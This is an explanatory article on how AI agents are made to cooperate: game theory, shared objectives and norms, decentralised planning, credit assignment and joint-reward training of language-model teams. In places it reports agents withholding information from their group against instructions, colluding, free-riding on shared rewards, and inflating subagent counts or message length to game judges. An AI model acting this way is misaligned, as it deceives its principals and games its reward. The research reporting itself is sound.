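# Shared Objectives and Norms for Cooperation Among AI Agents

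## What it means for several agents to share a goal, a preference or a norm

An agent is a program that observes, chooses actions and pursues a goal. A language model agent uses a large language model to choose its actions, and it can use tools and send messages. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same setting, where each agent's actions affect the others' results. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) lists traffic, social networks, consumer markets, automated bidding, finance and gaming among the areas where AI agents now interact.

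Designers have three main ways to make AI agents work together. They can give the agents a common goal, make each agent care about the others' results, or hold all of them to common rules. People would ordinarily say that any of these groups has "shared values", but a group can have one of the three without the other two.

### Games and equilibria

Most of the theory starts from reward, the number that a designer trains or tells an agent to maximize. Game theorists call it payoff or utility. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player and, for each player, a function that assigns a number to every combination of actions. Saying that an agent prefers one outcome to another means only that the agent's number is higher for the first. The number can represent money, trees planted or anything else.

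The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Agents A and B each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. A common version uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, with A's payoff written first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and the same goes for B, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes, which from best to worst are defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. The encyclopedia credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation,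 who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each offered freedom for confessing against the other.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a version closer to software. Two people share a network, and each runs either a correct program, which slows down when traffic builds up, or a defective one, which doesn't. If both programs are correct, each user is delayed by 1 millisecond. If both are defective, each is delayed by 3. If only one is defective, its user has no delay and the other user is delayed by 4 milliseconds. Each user therefore does better with the defective program, whichever program the other runs.

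An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0, and in every other cell of the table, at least one agent would gain by switching. An equilibrium can therefore be bad for everyone. A game can also have several equilibria. Suppose two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each gets 1 if they pick the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. "Both left" and "both right" are then equilibria, and neither is better.

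The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting (not cooperating), though all do better if all cooperate. Recent language models usually defect in it, as textbooks predict. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas and found that the modern ones always defected when they played only once. Kundu and colleagues told nine models to maximise the points they received and sampled each decision ten times. Eight defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose more or less at random.

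### A test for a shared objective

Agents have a shared objective when all of them rank the possible outcomes in the same order. To apply the test to the prisoner's dilemma, one lists the four outcomes with their scores:

| Outcome | A's score | B's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only A defects | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only B defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

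Two copies of one program can have the same instruction without sharing an objective. Suppose a developer tells copies A and B each to "maximise your own score". A's highest-ranked outcome is the one where only A defects, which B ranks lowest, because "your" refers to a different agent in each copy.

If the developer writes "maximise the total" instead, both copies rank the 6 first, the two 5s tied for second and the 2 last, so they pass the test. The dilemma also disappears, because A now gets a higher number by cooperating whatever B does (6 rather than 5 if B cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if B defects). Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make the same distinction using the example of a prize. Two agents have symmetric goals if each wants a prize that only one can win, but identical preferences if they are team-mates who win it together or not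 at all.

Mutual cooperation does not always give the highest total. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that some definitions of the prisoner's dilemma ensure that it does, by requiring the payoff for mutual cooperation to exceed the average of the two payoffs that arise when only one agent defects. The condition holds here, since 3 exceeds 2.5. If the 5 were 7, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma for agents that maximise their own scores, but agents that maximise the total would do best when exactly one of them defects, for a total of 7. These agents would still share an objective, but they would have to settle which of them defects.

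Game theorists often use a stricter condition than ranking outcomes in the same order. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same payoff as each other in any given outcome. The difference matters when results are uncertain. Suppose one agent values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 10, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. They rank the outcomes in the same order, but if each can choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, which is worth 5 to both, the first will gamble and the second will not. When chance is involved, agents have the same preferences only if they also rank gambles in the same order.

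*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents with a common reward can still differ in their available actions, observations and roles. Instructing agents to pursue an objective also does not guarantee that they adopt it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that several language models withheld information from their group even when instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

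Agents can also cooperate while failing the test, and copies are the most likely to do so. Kundu and colleagues told models that the other player's decision-making was some percentage similar to their own, and that each player was still trying to maximise its own points. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The payoffs above help explain the reasoning. Let b be the probability A assigns to B making the same switch as A. If both are cooperating and A considers defecting, A expects 1 with probability b and 5 with probability 1 − b, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4b. Once b reaches one half, that is no better than the 3 A already has.

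These models had not adopted a group goal. The researchers used another model to classify the written reasoning, and it found appeals to individual gain in every scenario but few appeals to the welfare of both players. Decision theorists dispute whether the reasoning is sound, since A's choice does not cause B's. One of the nine models, GPT 5.4 mini, kept defecting even at 100%.

### Goals, preferences and norms

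A goal is an outcome to bring about, such as a delivered parcel, a working program or the highest total. Agents that share a goal agree on which end states are better, but they may have no view about who should do what.

A preference can instead give weight to others. An agent adds a fraction w of the other agent's score to its own, so A values an outcome at (A's score) + w × (B's score). In the prisoner's dilemma with w = 1/2, A values defecting alone at 5, mutual cooperation at 4.5, cooperating alone at 2.5 and mutual defection at 1.5. B's values are the same with the two one-sided outcomes swapped. The agents give each other's scores the same weight but still disagree about which outcome is best, since each prefers to defect alone. Their objective becomes shared only at w = 1, when each counts the other's points as fully as its own and both value an outcome at the total score.

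A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. They may enforce it with sanctions, which are penalties for breaking the rule or rewards for following it. A norm determines what an agent may or must do, whatever the agent's goal. Two bidding programs that work for rival firms have opposing goals in an auction, but both can follow a rule against fake bids. Agents can also share a goal without having any norms.

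Human norms depend heavily on expectations. Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* that a social norm exists only if enough people believe that it exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and expect enough others to follow it. Whether they prefer to follow it themselves depends on those expectations. Someone who habitually tells the truth might stop if everyone else lied. Bicchieri uses the term only for informal rules, which a group may never enforce. Research on AI agents uses "norm" more broadly, to include rules that a designer writes down.

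### Norms and conventions

A convention is a way of acting that people or agents keep to because they all expect each other to, although other ways would work equally well. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) says that his 1969 account "still arguably constitutes the received view in philosophy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his conditions. In his account, everyone conforms to some regularity and expects the others to. Their preferences are roughly the same, and each wants everyone to conform, provided that all but one already do. There must also be a different regularity that would have worked if people had settled on it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right is an example, and driving on the left would work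 equally well.

The clearest way to tell a convention from a norm is to ask what an agent gets by breaking the rule while everyone else keeps it. Driving on one side of the road is a convention, because a driver who switches sides alone crashes. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects while the other cooperates gets 5 instead of 3. A rule of cooperating therefore fails Lewis's condition that each agent wants everyone to conform when all but one already do, and something besides the agent's own payoff has to sustain it. Sanctions can do this, but Bicchieri gives expectations the larger role. In her view, a social norm turns a game of partly conflicting interests into a coordination game, but for each player this lasts only while that player expects enough of the others to comply.

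The boundary between conventions and norms is not sharp. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, since people reproach those who depart from them. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, replied that a tendency is not enough, because agents could keep a convention without treating it as something they ought to do. Driving on the right is a convention by its structure, and it is also a norm where the police fine drivers for ignoring it.

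### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by how the agents' objectives relate to one another and by whether the people concerned want the agents to cooperate.

| Agents' objectives | Cooperation wanted | Cooperation unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| Mixed | Conflict | Collusion |
| Opposed | None possible | Collusion |

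Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite a shared objective, and agents miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of the best result open to them. Conflict here means any outcome, among agents whose interests partly clash, that could be improved for at least one agent without making another worse off. Mutual defection is a conflict in this sense, since both agents would gain by moving to mutual cooperation. The outcome in which A gets 5 and B gets 0 is not a conflict, because any change that helps B makes A worse off. The definition identifies inefficient outcomes regardless of whether they are fair. Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group or that nobody intended, such as an arrangement between sellers to keep prices high.

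A shared objective removes conflict by definition, because conflict requires objectives that differ. If two drivers both want to get past safely and they crash, the crash counts as miscoordination, not conflict. Agents with the same objective can still choose incompatible plans, or fail at credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to the group's result. Hammond and colleagues think these problems will ease as agents get better at communicating. One agent can announce its plan and the others can follow it, and none has a reason to lie. The same researchers are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse.

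A shared objective does not protect against collusion. The test for a shared objective compares only the rankings held by agents inside the group, and collusion harms people outside it.

Hammond and colleagues consider exactly identical objectives rare among people. Two human team-mates both want to win, for example, but each may want to score the winning point. Identical objectives are much easier to arrange among AI agents, most obviously when one person or company deploys several agents on a single task. Agents that work for different users will usually have mixed objectives, as their users do.

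In June 1980, twenty-two people met at Endicott House in Massachusetts for the first workshop on distributed AI. Much of the work that followed dealt with the easier case, in which one designer had built the agents to work together. Durfee wrote in a 1999 textbook chapter, *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, that such a group needs coherence, meaning that the agents want to work together, and competence, meaning that they know how. By 1994, when Durfee and Rosenschein compared the two fields in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, "multi-agent system" had become a fashionable name for almost any collection of interacting agents. Work on social dilemmas began separately with Robert Axelrod's 1980 computer tournaments, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Tewolde and colleagues trace that work through the learning algorithms of the 1990s and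 the deep reinforcement learning of the late 2010s, in which neural networks learn by trial, error and reward, to Concordia, a 2024 competition that put language model agents into dilemmas described in words. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues saw no real transfer to language model agents of the earlier techniques by which learning agents reward one another for cooperating.

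## Giving every agent the same reward

The simplest way to make agents cooperate is to give each one the group's result as its own reward. If three warehouse robots deliver a total of 40 parcels in an hour, each robot receives a reward of 40, however many it carried itself. This creates a common-payoff game, so no agent can gain at the group's expense and the social dilemma disappears. The agents may still do badly, because they usually see different parts of the situation and because each can learn little from a shared reward about how its own actions affected the result.

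### Identical interests, different information

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied the information problem long before anyone trained software agents this way. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) they defined a team as a group whose members have the same interests but receive different information and control different actions. Member i observes a signal yᵢ, which depends on the state of the world x, and follows a decision rule αᵢ that turns the signal into an action. The payoff u depends on everyone's actions and on the state. The team's problem is to find the rules that maximise the average payoff over all the states that might occur:

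E[u(α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ), x)]

Even when agents aren't selfish, they can earn less as a team because each sees only part of the information. Suppose two agents take orders for a workshop that can handle one order a day. Each agent receives one order, worth 10 or 4 with equal probability, and sees only its own. If exactly one agent accepts, the team earns the value of that order. If both accept or neither does, the team earns nothing. Their best strategy is for one agent to accept every order and the other to accept none, which earns 7 on average. Someone who saw both orders could always pick the larger one and earn 8.5 on average, which is 1.5 more.

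Marschak and Radner used comparisons of this kind to measure the value of communication. Suppose agent 1 can tell agent 2 what its own order is worth. Agent 1 then accepts whenever its order is worth 10, and agent 2 accepts whenever agent 1's order is worth 4. The team earns 10 on half the days and an average of 7 on the rest, again averaging 8.5 a day. One message a day recovers the whole loss, so it is worth sending if doing so reduces the team's earnings by less than 1.5.

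Identical interests do not guarantee that the agents find the best rules, either. If both accept only orders worth 10, the team earns 10 on the half of days when exactly one of them has such an order, for an average of 5. Neither agent can raise that average by changing its own rule alone, so they are in an equilibrium worth 5 when they could have had 7. Radner proved in 1962 that, roughly speaking, teams cannot get stuck in a worse equilibrium like this one when the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the actions. All-or-nothing choices such as accepting an order do not meet that condition.

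### The decentralised decision problem

Agents usually act many times, and each action changes what they face next. The standard model for a team in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2000, define it for m agents. One of their examples is a pair of robots pushing a box together. The model consists of:

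- a finite set of states S with a starting state s₀, where a state might record the positions of the robots and the box;
- a finite set of actions for each agent, which may depend on what it has just observed;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ), which give the chance of each next state once all the agents have acted;
- a reward R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ), which is a single number for the whole group;
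- a finite set of observations Ωⁱ for each agent, such as the readings of a robot's own camera;
- observation probabilities O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′), which give the chance that the agents observe o¹ to oᵐ after acting and reaching s′;
- a horizon T, the number of steps.

A local policy specifies what one agent does after each sequence of observations it might receive. A joint policy consists of one local policy per agent, and the aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. Each agent can act only on its own history, so a robot that detects the box slipping cannot assume that its partner has detected it too.

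With a single agent, the model becomes an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). If that agent also sees the true state, it becomes a Markov decision process (MDP). Bernstein and colleagues asked how hard it is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given total reward, for horizons shorter than the number of states. Earlier work had shown that this problem is P-complete for an MDP, and so solvable in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, which probably rules out a polynomial-time method. They proved that for a Dec-POMDP it is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. This means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Because P and NEXP are proven to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. The researchers expect any exact algorithm to need doubly exponential time in the worst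 case.

The number of joint policies grows quickly with the number of steps. If two agents each have two possible observations and two actions, then over three steps each agent can have 14 different histories. Each agent therefore has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 local policies, which combine into about 268 million joint policies. Adding a fourth step raises the number of joint policies to more than 10¹⁸.

In the proof, the difficulty comes from each agent having information the other lacks. The environment picks two squares of an enormous grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a type of tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for example if the squares are neighbours and the tiles do not match. The agents can be sure of losing nothing only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid, and deciding whether such a tiling exists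 is itself NEXP-complete. If both agents could see both squares, they would only need to find two tiles that follow the rules.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state, a single estimate of the situation that all the agents share. A channel that makes every observation public removes the extra difficulty, because the team can then act as one agent. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, however, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied. The two results are compatible because free and complete sharing is a special case. When sending messages reduces the team's reward, the agents must also decide when to send them.

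Goldman and Zilberstein also identified easier classes of problems, including some in which the agents' actions do not affect one another's surroundings, and gave two algorithms that solve useful goal-directed problems in polynomial time. A worst-case result also does not rule out good approximate solutions. Most practical work accepts approximate solutions and has the agents learn by trial and error.

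### Why one number teaches each agent little

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that preceded a high reward. When the whole group shares one reward, a high reward may be unrelated to a given agent's actions, which makes credit assignment hard.

When agents share a reward, each one finds it harder to learn the effect of its own actions as the team grows. Suppose the team's reward is the sum of the agents' contributions, and each contribution varies independently between attempts with a standard deviation of 1. One agent has to find out whether a certain action adds 1 to the total. The noise from one team-mate has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the effect, while the noise from 100 team-mates has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. Averaging over n attempts divides the noise by √n, so the agent with 100 team-mates needs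 100 times as many attempts to learn the same fact.

Long tasks also make it harder to assign credit, because a single reward at the end has to cover every decision along the way. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, cites runs of up to 1,500 coordinated steps in one commercial system. Most academic work trains on runs of about a hundred steps or fewer. Zhang infers that academic results may make credit assignment look easier than it is in deployment, but presents this as a qualitative warning, not a measured rate.

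### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a direct remedy around 2000, in papers such as *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001). Each agent receives the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here G is the team's result, z is what all the agents did, and z₋ᵢ is z with agent i removed. For example, three agents might receive a team reward equal to the number of different tasks they complete. Agents 1 and 2 both work on task A, and agent 3 works on task B.

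| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A | A | B |
| Common reward | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Team result without this agent | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three agents get the same common reward, even though task A has one more agent than it needs. The difference reward reveals this duplication. If agent 1 moves to task C, the team's result rises to 3. Removing any one agent would then lower it to 2, so each agent's difference reward is 1.

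The subtraction keeps each agent's incentives aligned with the team's. Agent i does not appear in G(z₋ᵢ), so its actions cannot change that term, and any change in its action changes its difference reward by exactly as much as the team's result. When agent 1 switches to task C, its own reward rises from 0 to 1 and the team's rises from 2 to 3. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other agents. In the example with 100 team-mates, it removes all of the noise, leaving only the agent's own contribution.

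The difference rewards in the table sum to 1, although the team earned 2, because difference rewards do not divide up the team's result. The Shapley value, an older idea from game theory, splits the whole result among the agents. It averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could have joined the team, which gives 1/2, 1/2 and 1 here. Calculating it requires knowing the result for many different subsets of the team.

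Even the plain difference reward requires knowing what the result would have been without the agent. This is easy to work out when the reward is a count of tasks, but nobody can observe how a finished research report would have turned out without one of its contributors. Wolpert and Tumer allowed the designer to replace the agent's action with a fixed default instead of removing the agent, but that too requires a simulator or an estimate. Agents can also fail to coordinate. If agents 1 and 2 both move to task C at once, the team's score is back at 2.

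### COMA, VDN and QMIX

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers used neural networks to learn the estimates that difference rewards require. Jakob Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trained a central critic, a network that predicts the total reward Q(s, a) the team can expect after the joint action a in state s. Their method, COMA, credits agent i with

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | τᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

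where τᵢ is the agent's history, πᵢ(a′ᵢ | τᵢ) is the probability it gives to action a′ᵢ, and the sum runs over all the actions it could have taken. The sum is the result the team would get on average if agent i chose again and the others kept their actions. Let agent 1 pick tasks A, B and C with equal probability while its team-mates work on A and B. The team's result is 2, 2 or 3, with an average of 7/3. Choosing A or B therefore earns agent 1 a credit of −1/3, and choosing C earns 2/3. The critic sees the whole situation, but the designer needs it only during training. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations, an arrangement that researchers call centralised training with decentralised execution.

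Value decomposition has the same purpose but starts from the team's total. Peter Sunehag and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, gave each agent its own value function and trained the sum to predict the common reward:

Q_tot = Q₁(τ₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, aₙ)

Every agent can then choose the highest-valued action on its own list, and the joint choice maximises the total. The weakness of this method, VDN, is that a sum cannot represent cases where one agent's contribution depends on what another does.

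QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a network that can mix the individual values in more complicated ways, depending on the state. It keeps one restriction, known as monotonicity:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. This keeps the convenient property that the agents can each choose separately and still arrive at the best joint action according to Q_tot. The restriction also excludes some very ordinary situations. Reduce the task example to two agents choosing at the same moment between A and B:

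| | Agent 2 on A | Agent 2 on B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 on A | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 1 on B | 2 | 1 |

If agent 1's value for A is at least as high as its value for B, monotonicity makes A at least as good as B for the team, whatever agent 2 does. But when agent 2 is on A, the team gets 1 if agent 1 is also on A and 2 if agent 1 is on B. If agent 1 values B more highly, the same contradiction appears when agent 2 is on B. QMIX therefore cannot represent this table exactly, and in general it cannot represent cases in which one agent's better action depends on what another agent chooses at the same time. This error can greatly reduce the team's reward. Kyunghwan Son and colleagues, in *QTRAN* (2019), tested a game that gave a reward of 8 if both agents chose a certain action, −12 if only one did and 0 otherwise. VDN and QMIX both learned to choose actions that gave 0.

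These methods are now mostly out of use, though their ideas survive in newer work. Chao Yu and colleagues found in 2021 that MAPPO, a simpler method that combines a common reward with a central critic, often matched or beat the more elaborate ones on standard tests. Some recent work drops the critic as well. *MAGRPO* (2026), a paper on controlling antennas in a wireless network, uses MAPPO to warm up the agents, then continues training without a critic by comparing the team's whole attempts with one another. Training for language model teams has moved in the same direction. Zhang's survey still lists a few descendants of the older methods, including Agent Q-Mix, which builds on QMIX, and SHARP, which uses Shapley values.

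### Training language model teams on joint reward

The usual starting point is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the "group" is a set of attempts at the same question and not a set of agents. The model makes K attempts, a checker scores each one, and attempt j receives the advantage

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

If one attempt out of four succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Training makes the successful attempt more likely and the others less likely. The simplest way to apply this to a team is to score the team's final answer and give every agent in the attempt the same advantage.

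One early method of this kind is Multi-Agent GRPO (2025), which is unrelated to the wireless algorithm that is also abbreviated MAGRPO. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), it treats cooperation between language models as a Dec-POMDP and trains the agents jointly, although each acts separately afterwards. Its designers applied it to writing and coding tasks. *MAS-OPD* (2026) says that the method has no separate rewards for different roles. It compares complete multi-turn conversations between the agents and applies the resulting advantage to every agent that took part. *History Matters* (2026) reports a comparison in which methods without a central critic did well on fairly short tasks with frequent rewards, while a central critic worked better when tasks were long or rewards rare. This is consistent with the problem of credit assignment, since it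 is hardest to tell which actions contributed to the result when a long task gives only one final score.

Search is the most common application. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a system of three agents that rewrite a query, rank the documents found and answer the question. All three run on one model and learn from the score of the final answer.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, used the common advantage in a larger team. A lead agent splits a broad request, such as filling in a table about dozens of entities, and hands the parts to as many as ten subagents at a time, which search in parallel. All of them are copies of one small model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers chose a single outcome reward on purpose, arguing that more complex credit schemes give agents more to exploit. They then tested the system on WideSearch,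 a set of 200 table-filling tasks, and also trained a single agent on the same data. The scores measure how many of the table's individual entries were right, with 100 as the maximum:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.1 | 28.1 |
| Team | 31.2 | 40.0 |

Working as a team accounts for 11 or 12 points, and training on the joint reward adds another 8.8. The trained team came close to the 41.3 scored by a single agent running DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. It also kept improving when it grew to ten subagents, whereas the untrained team got worse, probably because its lead agent could not reconcile the subagents' conflicting answers. Still, the trained team got a whole table right in only 0.4% of attempts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward cannot distinguish a bad plan by the lead agent from a mistake by a subagent, and they did not compare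 it with a reward that can.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoided the question by training only one member of the team. In the agent swarm that the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes, an orchestrator learns to create subagents and assign them work, while the subagents stay frozen at an earlier stage of training. The company's reason is credit assignment: a correct answer does not prove that every subagent worked well, and a wrong one does not prove that they all failed. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* page compares the arrangement to a football team in which only the coach trains. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

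r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards creating subagents, because otherwise the orchestrator tends to revert to doing everything itself. The second rewards subtasks that the subagents complete, because an orchestrator with only the first bonus learns to create many subagents with nothing useful to do. The last term scores the final result. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that eventually only the final result is rewarded.

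On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the swarm scored 78.4% and the same model working alone scored 60.6%. But the lone agent reached 74.9% when it could clear its working memory as it filled up, so most of the gap may come from memory rather than teamwork. On WideSearch, the swarm scored 79.0 and the single agent 72.7, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Both tests compared a swarm with a single agent, so they do not measure how much the reward contributed. Moonshot has kept the method, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page now advertises up to 300 subagents.

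In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a method called M-GRPO to train a main agent and its subagents with different rewards. The main agent receives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. A subagent's reward mixes group and individual performance. It receives 0.1 for format, 0.4 if the main agent's answer is correct, and up to 0.5 from a language model that rates its work. With the right format, a subagent that does excellent work therefore receives 0.6 even if the main agent's answer is wrong, while one that does useless work receives 0.5 if the answer is correct.

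Hong and colleagues compared three set-ups on three search benchmarks. Training both agents worked better than training only the main agent, and a single agent came last in the training curves. The comparison with the single agent is weaker evidence because the two-agent system used twice as many processors. The researchers call the balance between the 0.4 and 0.5 weights crucial, but their experiments did not vary the weights, only which agents learned and how the data was aligned.

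Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, ran the most direct test of a common reward against a more selective one. Their method, LEAD-RL, starts from the team's advantage and filters it for each subagent. A separate language model, which knows the correct answer, labels every subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports keep the advantage only when it is positive, harmful ones only when it is negative, and neutral ones always. With the numbers from the GRPO example, the author of a misleading report in a successful attempt gets 0 instead of +1.73, and the author of a useful report in a failed attempt gets 0 instead of −0.58. All the versions began from the same model, which had already learned from example runs. The results on BrowseComp were:

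| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Everyone, common reward | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Everyone, filtered reward | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Training on the common reward left the team slightly less accurate than before. The filtered version scored a point higher than the starting model and 2.5 points higher than the version trained on the common reward. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and luck could explain much of the gaps in accuracy. The drop in the number of steps is less likely to be luck. Most of the system's improvement came earlier, when learning from examples raised its accuracy from 58.0% to 72.5%.

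The evidence therefore supports joint training more strongly than any particular way of dividing the reward. WideSeek-R1 improved considerably when every agent received the same reward, but it started from a small model with much room to improve, while LEAD-RL's team started from a model that already delegated well and did slightly worse with a shared reward. Of the 84 works in Zhang's selective catalogue, 15 combine several kinds of reward and 10 use a shared one.

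### Free-riding

An agent that shares a common reward receives the same amount whether it worked or not. In the task example, agent 1 could stop working on task A and still receive a reward of 2.

Economists usually trace free-riding to private costs. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyses partners who share their joint output but each bear the cost of their own effort. If ten partners split the proceeds equally, a partner whose work adds 1 to the total receives only 0.1 of it, and so won't do the work if the effort costs them 0.3. A firm cannot pay its entire revenue to each of ten people, but a designer can give the full team reward to each of ten AI agents, because the reward is a number that can be copied. An agent then receives the whole 1 and does the work. The problem returns if the designer also penalises each agent individually, for example for the length of its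 output, and the penalty for doing the work exceeds what the work adds to the team's result.

Learning agents can end up idle even when they face no individual penalty for acting. Sunehag and colleagues described this "lazy agent" problem in their work on VDN. Once one agent has learned to do something useful, a second agent that is still experimenting mostly gets in its way and lowers the shared reward, so the second agent learns to stay idle.

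Zhang lists the same failure, in which a subagent contributes almost nothing and receives equal credit, among the recurring problems of language model teams. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that the share of helpful reports fell from 27.1% to 21.2% under the common reward, although the team's accuracy barely changed. The lead agent can also exploit a common reward by creating more subagents without improving the answer. Xu and colleagues countered this by averaging the training signal over all the agents in an attempt, so that a larger team does not get more weight.

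Freezing subagents stops them from learning to free-ride, but also from learning to cooperate better, and a fixed partner can discourage the learning agent from cooperating. In a toy experiment in *MAPoRL* (2025), a learning agent tended to avoid collaborating when its partner collaborated with a fixed probability of 50, 60 or 70%. Two agents that learned together collaborated far more often.

The other defence is to score each agent's own work. In M-GRPO, an idle subagent doesn't earn the part of its reward that depends on the judge's rating, even if its team-mates succeed. LEAD-RL's filter does less against idleness, because it withholds credit for a success only from misleading reports. It treats a report that adds nothing as neutral, so the agent that wrote it still shares in the team's success. Using a judge also gives agents the judge's score as a new target to optimize. Zhang warns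 that agents learn to write longer messages when a judge scores messages, and that a judge from the same model family as the agents can drift along with them until its scores carry no information.

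## Rewards that count the results of other agents

A fully common reward hides the difference between what an agent achieved and what its team-mates achieved. A designer can keep that difference, and still give each agent a stake in the others' results, by mixing the two:

reward = (1 − w) × own result + w × group average

At w = 0 each agent works only for itself, and at w = 1 all of them receive the same number.

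OpenAI used this formula to train OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. The company called w "team spirit". It wanted only to win matches, so it used the mixture to ease credit assignment, not to settle a conflict of interest. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Farhi and colleagues, 2019) explains that a low team spirit gives each agent a clearer signal while it is learning basic skills. In the paper's comparison, agents with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest at first, but agents with 0.3 or 0.5 soon overtook them. The researchers expected 1.0 to work best later, but the comparison covered only early training.

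### How much weight cooperation needs

In a social dilemma, w has to be large enough to change what an agent gains by defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, agent A's mixed rewards are:

| A's choice | B's choice | A's own score | Group average | A's mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 2.5 | 5 − 2.5w |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5w |
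| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If B defects, A does better by cooperating when 2.5w > 1, or w > 0.4. If B cooperates, A does better by cooperating only when 3 > 5 − 2.5w, or w > 0.8. In this game, the w needed for A to cooperate with a cooperator is therefore twice the w needed for A to cooperate with a defector.

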